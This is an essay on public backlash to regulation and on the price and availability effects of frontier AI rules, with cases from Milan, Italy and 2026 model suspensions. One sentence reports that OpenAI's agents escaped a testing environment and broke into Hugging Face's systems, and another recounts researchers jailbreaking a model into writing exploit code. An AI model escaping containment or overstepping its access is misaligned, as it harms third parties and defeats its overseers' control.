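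The rule had several advantages that the interlock lacked. Most people wanted to keep children away from pornography, even though few thought the checks would work. Many never faced a check, since 40 per cent told Ipsos that they never use pornography sites. Of the rest, far more said they were unlikely to prove their age to such a site than likely to. But anyone who objected could get a VPN or use one of the many sites that ignored the law, which is less effort than joining a protest. Also, few people want to campaign publicly for easier access to pornography.

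Ministers evidently decided they could go further. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced fines of £730,000 for one pornography provider. A ban on social media for under-16s is expected to follow in March 2027, according to TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act*. The ban could be harder to enforce without annoying people, because far more adults use social media. Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s, though support softens* reports that support falls to about half if everyone has to upload an ID or credit card, perhaps because adults would then face the checks themselves.

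### What happened to votes in Milan

Letters and marches show that some people are angry, but not how many will change their vote. The best evidence on votes comes from Milan. In July 2018 its centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced Area B, a zone covering 72 per cent of the city that would be closed to the most polluting cars on weekdays from 7.30 am to 7.30 pm. Lega, a populist right-wing party, led the opposition and accused the mayor of punishing the poor. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, examined whether owners of the banned cars then voted for Lega.

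Simply comparing owners of banned and permitted cars could mislead, because diesel drivers tend to drive more than petrol drivers, and people with old cars may have different politics from people with new ones. European emissions standards sort cars into classes, with higher numbers for newer and cleaner models. Milan's ban covered Euro 4 diesel cars but not Euro 4 petrol cars or any Euro 5 cars, which made a fairer comparison possible.

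YouGov surveyed 1,073 car owners for the researchers in January 2021. The sample included 293 people who had owned a Euro 4 diesel when the mayor announced the ban, and 412 who had owned one of the three similar types that escaped it. The researchers' estimate of the ban's effect, δ, was in essence

δ = (diesel Euro 4 − petrol Euro 4) − (diesel Euro 5 − petrol Euro 5)

where each term is the share of those owners who voted for Lega in the European Parliament election of May 2019. The first bracket contains the effect of the ban plus any ordinary difference between diesel and petrol drivers. The second contains only the ordinary difference, because the ban affected neither group, so subtracting it leaves the effect of the ban. This works if diesel and petrol drivers differ by the same amount in both classes. The main estimates also adjusted for age, sex, education and income.

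Owning a banned car raised the chance of voting for Lega by an average of 13.5 percentage points, in a sample where 24.4 per cent voted for the party. The effect is large but imprecisely estimated. Six versions of the calculation gave results from 9 to 18 points, and two of them weren't statistically significant at the usual level.

Two checks make the result more believable. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the ban had covered Euro 5 diesels. Owners of Euro 4 diesels also had not been moving towards Lega in the elections before the announcement. A remaining weakness is that people had to remember in 2021 how they had voted in 2019.

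The owners reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 per cent of a typical resident's annual income. Most of that loss was still to come when they voted, because the ban didn't apply to Euro 4 diesels until October 2019. Like the people who wrote the saccharin letters, they were responding to a loss that the authorities had announced but not yet imposed.

These drivers had not turned against environmentalism either. They were no less likely than other owners to support cutting emissions, and more likely to express interest in donating to a local anti-smog group. But they objected to paying for clean air themselves, and were 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was mainly a job for governments and big firms. Colantone and colleagues mention a survey of Yellow Vest activists with a similar result, in which many worried about the environment and wanted fairer policies.

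Milan also paid some owners to replace their cars, on average €2,328 in 2019 and €3,557 in 2020. Drivers who received money were no more likely to vote for Lega than drivers whose cars had escaped the ban. Among drivers who received nothing, the shift toward Lega was about 21 points. This is encouraging for anyone designing a costly rule, but it doesn't prove that the payments kept people from switching. The survey recorded who had received money by January 2021, and those paid under the 2020 scheme can't have had it when they voted. They may have expected it, or people who apply for municipal grants may already be less inclined to vote for Lega.

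The ban survived. It affected about 17 per cent of the city's vehicles, and Lega's new voters came mostly from small parties, with no detectable loss to the mayor's own party. Sala won re-election in 2021. A rule can cost a minority enough to change many of their votes without endangering the politician responsible, if everyone else is content. In Ontario, by contrast, the governing party itself lost between 4 and 10 per cent of the vote in precincts near a wind turbine, according to a study by Leah Stokes that Colantone and colleagues cite.

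### Rules that people accepted

The closest comparison with saccharin is cyclamate, another artificial sweetener. The FDA banned it in 1969 over cancer found in animals, and Congress left the ban in place even though cyclamate was common in diet drinks. Consumers could switch to saccharin, but when the FDA moved to ban that too eight years later, they had no substitute left. The availability of a substitute is the obvious difference between the two cases, though other things had also changed, including Americans' trust in their government after Vietnam and Watergate.

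The phase-out of leaded petrol in the United States cost drivers money for two decades, but no movement arose to bring lead back. From 1975 most new cars needed unleaded petrol, which usually cost a few cents more per gallon, and some drivers illegally used leaded petrol to save money. Owners of older cars could still buy leaded petrol for years, and few of those cars were left when the final ban for road vehicles came in 1996. The extra few cents were also hard to notice while oil prices were swinging for other reasons.

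Europe's cookie notices irritate almost everybody but have not set off mass protests. European law requires websites to get consent before they store most tracking files on a visitor's device, so Europeans have spent years clicking through pop-ups, often several a day. In 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the number of notices. They are frequent, obvious and hard to escape, but each one takes only a second or two, and a burden has to be big enough to be worth fighting, however often it recurs.

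Automatic seat belts are even harder to explain by everyday costs alone. Many American cars of the late 1980s and early 1990s had a motorised shoulder belt that slid into place when the driver got in. The mechanism often failed, and The Truth About Cars describes one that kept deploying and retracting throughout a drive. This was arguably worse than the interlock, yet it caused only minor grumbling. By then most Americans believed in seat belts and had dropped the old idea that it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash.

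### A test for costs that provoke backlash

These cases raise five questions about a regulatory cost: whether it is frequent, visible, traceable to a government decision, hard to avoid, and much larger for some people than for others. These questions need to be asked separately about each way frontier AI rules might hurt the public, such as higher prices, lost products or smaller savings.

The answers below are rough judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way.

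| Rule | Frequent | Visible | Traceable | Hard to avoid | Unequal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Congress banned it |
| Saccharin ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Congress blocked it |
| French fuel tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside cities | Yes | Government cancelled the rise |
| Milan car ban | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Affected drivers switched votes; ban survived |
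| UK age checks | For some | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Petition failed; government extending checks |
| Cyclamate ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Ban survived |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Barely | Partly | Not at first | Partly | Phase-out completed |
| Cookie notices | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Irritation, no revolt |
| Automatic belts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Minor grumbling |

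The evidence is strongest for inequality, because Milan and Ontario are the only cases here in which researchers compared people who bore a cost with similar people who didn't. But the Milan drivers may have switched because they lost a lot of money rather than because others lost less. The study can't separate these explanations, since nobody in Milan faced an equally large loss that everyone shared. The drivers' views on who should pay suggest that fairness mattered. But the interlock treated every buyer of a new car alike and still enraged them, so even a cost that falls equally can cause backlash.

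Whether people can avoid the cost seems almost as important. The two sweeteners make a good natural comparison, and the British checks fit the pattern. But this is an interpretation of three cases, and no one has tested it the way Colantone and colleagues tested the effect of the car ban. The interlock is a partial exception because a handy owner could disconnect it.

The costs were visible and traceable in every backlash, as Arnold's theory predicts, and both traits are probably close to necessary. But most of the cases without a backlash had them too, so they don't explain much on their own.

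The idea that frequent costs provoke more backlash is mostly a guess. Cookie notices are by far the most frequent cost in the table and the least consequential, while Milan's drivers changed their votes largely because of a single big loss. Repetition may matter mainly because it reminds people of a cost they already resent.

The list leaves out two conditions. The burden has to be large enough for people to care about, whether in money or in freedom, and they have to doubt that the purpose is worth it. The second condition matters because the automatic belt scores about the same as the interlock on the five questions, yet people reacted differently, most plausibly because they had changed their minds about seat belts. A government that passes the same rule ten years later, after persuading the public, may avoid a backlash.

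The bigger problem is that historians and journalists write about cases like the interlock because they failed spectacularly. American federal agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that imposed a visible, unavoidable cost but drew little protest. A list of famous failures can show what they had in common, but not how often rules with the same features fail. The famous cases would look much the same whether one such rule in a hundred provoked a revolt or half of them did.

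## Would frontier rules raise the price of AI?

Disclosure and audit rules would probably add a few cents a month to the price of an AI subscription, if anything. The underlying estimates are rough, but the costs are so small relative to the leading developers' revenue that even a large error would hardly matter to customers. Safety filters could cost more because they use computing power every time someone asks a model a question.

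### What compliance costs a developer

Before California passed SB 53, officials estimated its cost to the state but not to the companies. In its fiscal analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations expected the Justice Department to spend about $2 million a year, mostly on eight staff, or around 5 cents per Californian. The draft it analyzed required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

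Federal officials estimated how much work a similar rule would create for companies, though the rule never took effect. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). Business groups said this estimate was much too low. The head of a crypto payments company thought the rule could cost a company up to $815,500 a year.

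Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected that official estimates are generally too low. To check, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. His most striking comparison is for a California privacy rule, not a frontier AI rule. It requires businesses to write a risk assessment if their use of personal data could seriously harm people's privacy. The state's economists estimated 120 hours for the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580.

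This is weak evidence that officials underestimate costs. ChatGPT's own range for the privacy rule was 90 to 250 hours, which includes the official figure. For the federal reporting rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, below the official 333, and Claude estimated 1,140. Rinehart also didn't compare any of these answers with what a company actually spent. Official estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

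In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart applied the same method to a frontier bill, the RAISE Act. The language models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. If lawyers did all the work at $500 an hour, the highest estimate would come to about $1.4 million. These estimates were for a stricter version of the bill than the final one, since it required regular outside audits and barred developers from releasing "unreasonably" risky models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's law.

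The most detailed study, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the AI Act that the European Parliament had proposed. The analysis assumed that each new model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. The table shows the estimated costs for models of four sizes.

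| Training compute (operations) | In-house evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

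The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to make them look cheap. It didn't price better security against theft, which could easily cost more than everything in the table. It also left out incident reporting, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists among the final duties for the most capable models. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, a company would spend €14 million on a model that cost about €2 billion.

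Rules on uses of AI can cost each company as much as this, and they bind far more companies. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), Rinehart also used language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The state's water board warned that even Excel workbooks might fall under the bill. A law this broad could raise prices at shops and banks that have never trained a model.

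### What an outside audit costs

Audits are harder to price because hardly anyone sells them yet. The Future Society estimates that outside evaluation would cost €101,000 to €410,000 per model, based on conversations with experts and the cost of checks in other regulated industries. It assumes the evaluation would be a fairly standard product test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more demanding system, in which auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses its own models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff, see confidential records and keep monitoring the company between the main audits, because a finding can go out of date within days. The paper describes four levels of assurance, the top two of which aren't yet feasible. It recommends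 the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, which gives auditors deeper access and relies less on what the company tells them, for the leading developers.

Current practice is far more modest. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could address seven questions agreed in advance but couldn't query the main model involved. At the highest salary in the Future Society's estimate, about €425,000 a year, their combined 18 days of work would have cost roughly €31,000.

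A proper audit would need more people, and perhaps a lot of computing power. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model's internal workings, the number of queries the auditor could make and the size of the program used to analyse the answers. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, so a company might keep some of its secrets by paying for more testing. But access mattered most when the auditor had to detect whether the developer had swapped in a false answer. The experiments used small models, so they don't show what the extra testing would cost at the frontier.

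Salaries at least give a rough ceiling on the cost of audits. If a developer had to pay for 100 full-time auditors at $500,000 each, which is far more than any current proposal clearly requires, it would cost $50 million a year.

### Which costs reach customers

Pass-through is the share of a company's added cost that its customers pay through higher prices. It depends heavily on whether the cost grows with use. A safety report is a fixed cost, since it takes the same work whether a model has a thousand users or a billion.

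Suppose a company sells one kind of subscription and chooses the price that earns it the most. At a price of p dollars a month it has 300 − 10p million subscribers. Each subscriber costs c dollars a month to serve, and the company also has fixed costs of F million dollars a month. Its monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is

(p − c)(300 − 10p) − F

which is highest when

p = (30 + c) / 2

If a subscriber costs $10 to serve, the best price is $20 and the company has 100 million subscribers. Suppose reports and audits add $8 million a month in fixed costs. The best price is still $20, because F doesn't appear in the second formula, so the owners pay the full $8 million. Raising the price to $21 would drive away 10 million subscribers and lower profit by another $10 million a month.

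If a rule instead adds $2 to the monthly cost of serving each subscriber, the best price rises to $21. With the simple demand curve in this example, customers and owners each pay half the added cost. When many companies compete and all face the same extra cost, customers usually pay nearly all of it, because prices were already close to cost. If some rivals are exempt, the regulated companies can't pass on as much without losing customers to them.

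Fixed costs can still raise prices in the long run. If they drive a company out of the market or keep one from entering, the remaining companies face less competition and can charge more. Many AI companies are losing money to win customers, so they aren't charging the price that would earn the most today, and their investors may absorb a new cost for years.

### The cost of safety filters

Running a safety filter costs money on every query. A common filter is a smaller model that reads what the user types and what the main model answers, and stops the exchange if it looks like help with, for example, a biological weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reported that such filters raised the computing cost of running a model by 23.7 per cent. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version added only about 1 per cent. The newer version runs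 a check that uses very little computing on every exchange, and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

In the example above, where each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, the older filters would add $2.37 to that cost and raise the best price by about $1.20. The newer filters would add 10 cents to the cost and 5 cents to the price. Both cost estimates come from one company and are for filters that cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects, so a rule that required filters against many kinds of misuse could cost more.

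American frontier laws don't require filters. Anthropic was already using them before SB 53 took effect, so its customers would be paying for them without the law. The law could matter if a company later wanted to save money by removing a filter it had promised in its published framework, but the company could revise the framework.

### A $100 million compliance bill

Suppose OpenAI had to spend $100 million a year complying with frontier rules. This figure is deliberately high, dozens of times the Future Society's estimate for its largest model. It would pay for 200 specialists at $500,000 each, half at the company and half at outside auditors.

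OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The compliance bill would be 0.2 per cent of that. If the company raised every price by the same percentage, a $20 monthly plan would cost 4 cents more. Annualised revenue projects a recent month's sales over a whole year, so it can overstate what a growing company has actually earned. Using OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, multiplied by four, would make the increase 5 cents.

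Subscribers might pay more if OpenAI passed the whole cost of the rules on to them, rather than sharing it with the businesses that buy access by the query. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers across consumer and business plans. Each would then pay at most $1 more a year, or about 8 cents a month. If OpenAI instead raised all its prices by the same percentage, the rules would have to cost it $2.5 billion a year to add $1 a month to a $20 plan.

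The percentage would be even smaller for Anthropic, which had third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A developer with $500 million in revenue, which would only just count as large in California, would have fewer models to test and wouldn't need 200 specialists. Spending the same $100 million would take 20 per cent of its revenue, but $4 million, about enough for two or three models at the Future Society's rates, would take less than 1 per cent.

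For now, investors, rather than customers, may pay for compliance. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that OpenAI was still far from profitable. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) put its operating loss for the quarter at about $10.9 billion, or $118 million a day. The assumed compliance bill for a full year is therefore less than OpenAI lost in an average day that quarter.

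Investors will eventually want a profit, and this could push prices up far more than regulation. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated that to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would need annual revenue in ten years' time of $347 billion on favourable assumptions and $1.3 trillion on more cautious ones. OpenAI could reach that revenue by selling much more AI at low prices, but the favourable case also assumes that it keeps 40 per cent of its revenue as cash, which would be hard without some power to raise prices.

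### Price cuts and usage limits

Customers already see much bigger price changes unrelated to frontier rules. In June 2026 Google cut its entry-level AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and its most expensive plan from $250 to $200, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits*. The smaller cut saves a subscriber $36 a year, compared with the $1 in the worked example. The Straits Times credits "aggressive price cuts" with helping OpenAI win back customers.

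Companies can also change how much use a subscription includes. Anthropic sold a $100-a-month Claude Max plan that promised five times the usage of its basic paid plan, and a $200 plan that promised twenty times. A customer, Karl Kahn, sued Anthropic in June 2026, alleging that the limits were hard to understand and that the company had changed them without clear notice. Anthropic declined to comment. If a company quietly cuts the usage limit on a $200 plan by 10 per cent, its heaviest users in effect pay 11 per cent more for each query.

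Every answer uses computing power that the provider must pay for, so a heavy user can easily cost more than a subscription brings in. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's $200 plan let its heaviest users consume $600 to $1,500 of computing a month, at the prices Anthropic charges software developers. Providers can also loosen limits. The Chinese technology blog 数码速览 reported in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026) that OpenAI removed the cap on text chats for free users in August.

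A few cents of regulatory cost would go unnoticed among changes like these, as the extra cost of unleaded petrol did among swings in the oil price. A developer could draw attention to it by printing a "safety regulation fee" on its bills, but a fee of 8 cents might just convince customers that the law cost them little. Many of those who still objected could switch to a rival or a free plan.

Heavier rules could affect prices more, mainly by delaying sales. Suppose the government blocked a new OpenAI model for 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. If the model would have raised the company's revenue by 10 per cent, OpenAI would lose about $600 million in sales, six times the assumed yearly cost of compliance. It couldn't easily recover the money by charging more for its older models if rivals were free to sell newer ones. An order against a cheaper new model would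 hurt customers more directly, because they would have to keep paying for a more expensive one.

A pause could raise or lower the price of AI. Developers could answer queries with the chips they would otherwise have used to train larger models, which should make AI cheaper. But new models have helped to lower the price of a given level of quality, and a pause would prevent some further reductions. A rule that capped the total supply of chips would more clearly raise prices.

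### Would the rules keep out new companies?

Critics of regulation argue that its greatest harm, which doesn't appear on anyone's bill, is the loss of products and inventions that rules discourage people from creating. Joshua Levine described this loss in a June 2025 paper for the Cato Institute. If the paperwork deters new companies, prices could also rise, even though compliance costs very little, because customers would have fewer companies to choose from.

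This has happened under other laws. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the European Union's strict privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, but a fall that large must have included some that people would have valued.

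The privacy law applied to tiny app makers as well as to Google, whereas the American frontier laws exempt smaller developers from most duties. A new company must also spend heavily on computing before it reaches the frontier. If its investors can pay about €2 billion for a model, another €1.4 million for tests and documents is unlikely to deter them.

The objection becomes stronger if lawmakers lower the thresholds. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes nearly twenty times as large a share of the investment in a 10^24 model as in a 10^26 model, because much of the work is the same for both. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect SB 53's definitions to expand over time. A duty that costs OpenAI almost nothing could then deter a smaller company from training its own model.

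Levine's evidence on Europe is less convincing. He points out that the seven largest American technology companies are worth twenty times as much as the seven largest in the European Union, and blames European regulation for much of the difference. But Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of regulation. Most of the gap also opened before the AI Act existed.

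Prices in the United States have not moved as Levine's argument would predict. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Google and OpenAI spent the year undercutting their rivals. Any effect the law has had on competition so far has been too weak to stop prices from falling. The law could still keep later prices higher than they would otherwise be, because a company it discouraged in 2026 might not have had a product to sell until 2028.

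Levine has a stronger case against rules that require companies to get approval before releasing or changing a model. A start-up can budget for a report, but not for a decision that might take two weeks or a year, and its money may run out while it waits. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. If frontier rules do make AI noticeably more expensive, the cause is more likely to be this kind of delay than the cost of paperwork.

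## Would people lose AI products or wait longer for new features?

People have already lost AI products because of government action. The largest case came in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off its best public model for 19 days. Frontier AI rules caused none of the major cases. The June order relied on export controls, and the best-known European cases came from privacy and competition law. Still, the June order is the closest example of the third level of strictness, a power to block releases, because it had the same effect on users.

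### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government directed the company on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

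An order restricting foreigners' access also shut out Americans. The law firm Steptoe explains that, under export law, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so it needs a licence. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everybody but kept its other models available.

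The government was worried about "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones of its own, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after fairly modest changes, which suggests it wasn't set on keeping the model off the market.

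One of these changes was a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future models, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In the letter, the secretary warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Mythos 5 had already returned on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July.

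The only federal policy written specifically for frontier models at the time was a voluntary one, an executive order of 2 June that invited developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. The newsletter mAIn Street's *US Govt orders Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5* noted that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, officials used a different law to impose a mandatory requirement.

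The FRONTIER Act, introduced three weeks after Fable 5 returned, would let the commerce secretary do something similar more formally. Even a provisional order could last more than twice as long. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no details of the security concern, and said it supports a power to block unsafe models if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process. A law like that might make suspensions rarer, or it might only make them easier to defend in court.

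### How customers and the public reacted

Many paying customers were furious. mAIn Street described Reddit users who had bought expensive plans to get Fable 5, lost work halfway through, and wanted their money back. Anthropic offered refunds until 20 June. *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that many people who had paid $220 could get only half of it back, and that anyone who had subscribed through Apple had to ask Apple for a refund. It added that most users would rather have had the model back.

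They complained again when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic at first let subscribers use up to half their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this was less than the company had originally offered. Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By then much of the anger was about Anthropic's prices and filters, and little of it was about the government.

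Commentators disagreed about whom to blame. Fortune (2026) quoted one who called the order "simply cartoonish" because the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. A cybersecurity researcher thought Anthropic had provoked the order by describing its product as a weapon in press releases. Foreign users had lost the model because of a government they couldn't vote out. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI, Sobhan reported.

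Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, when Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost a week. Fifty-six per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation to say whom they trusted to judge the model's safety, while 30 per cent trusted the government more and 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more. Eighty-one per cent supported giving the federal government the authority to block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk".

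That wording makes it easy to say yes, since it presents the risk as real and doesn't mention losing anything. Verasight also gave no neutral option. Even so, support for a blocking power was strikingly high given that there was an actual shutdown at the time. Adults under 30 were about three times as likely as those over 65 to have used Claude in the past month, but they were nearly as likely to support the power, at 80 per cent compared with 84 per cent.

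Fable 5 was an easy product to lose, though. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but it was available for only three days, so few people had probably come to depend on it. Only 9 per cent of the Americans Verasight asked had used any version of Claude in the past month. Users could go back to an older Claude model or switch to ChatGPT. Similarly, people accepted the ban on cyclamate while they still had saccharin. An order against a model that millions had used every day for a year would be a much harder test of public acceptance, judging by the protests when companies retire old models.

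### A model people had to wait for

In the same weeks, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, later than planned. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and the public got the model on 9 July.

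The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the approved partners. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had just shut down a rival's model. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, warning in its announcement that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*).

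OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more positive once the model was out. He said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His praise may have been sincere or intended to help with OpenAI's next release.

The GPT-5.6 delay was only slightly shorter than the Fable 5 suspension, and the new model was presumably just as useful to the people who wanted it. But nobody had bought GPT-5.6 yet, so users lost nothing they already had and nobody needed a refund. Officials should therefore cause less anger if they use their power before a model's release rather than afterwards.

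### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, which is true only if "general" means worldwide. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. It refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

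The authority acted under the European Union's privacy law. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data on such a scale and no way to keep out children under 13, and that a fault had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing more about its use of data, letting Europeans object to that use, and adding an age question. Neither the objections nor the changes had much to do with how capable the model was.

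For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italians' output after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent for the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

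*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, casts doubt on that fall of half. In its data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, less experienced Italians produced more and better code just after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on bad answers, which the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave quite often. Programmers rely on AI far more heavily now, so neither study is a good guide to how a similar ban would affect them today.

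Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini, who leads Lega, the party that opposed Milan's car ban, called the decision to block ChatGPT in Italy disproportionate. Some people mocked the block and many looked into VPNs, but there were no protests like those of the Yellow Vests. Italians could get around the block in minutes, and ChatGPT had been out for only four months.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several well-known AI products. The table shows the delay between each product's first launch and its launch in the European Union.

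| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition |

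Google postponed Bard's launch in Europe after Ireland's privacy regulator said the company hadn't given it enough information. The same regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, so it delayed the launch there. The version it released in Europe in 2025 could chat but lacked some features available in the US.

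Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a European competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with theirs. Apple said complying could force it to weaken users' security. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs from the start, which fits this explanation because the law's duties covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs. But Apple was also still adding languages. French, German, Italian and Spanish versions arrived with the European launch, so many Europeans would have had little use for the product before then.

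In cases like these, it's hard to tell how much of the delay is due to the law and how much to the company's own choice. Apple decided that the legal risk wasn't worth taking, but it also had a reason to make the law look burdensome. Margrethe Vestager, then the European competition commissioner, took the delay as an admission that Apple's plans would restrict competition.

The AI Act's chapter on the most capable models can't have directly caused the first three delays, because its duties began only in August 2025. Companies might have held products back in anticipation, but they named other laws at the time. Rules on personal data and competition are more likely to delay a launch in one region than a requirement to report on catastrophic risk, because a company has to change the product for that region, while the risk report is the same wherever the model is sold.

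Ordinary Europeans put up with this quietly. The most organised complaint was corporate lobbying, an open letter from Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and other companies in September 2024.

### When safety makes a product worse

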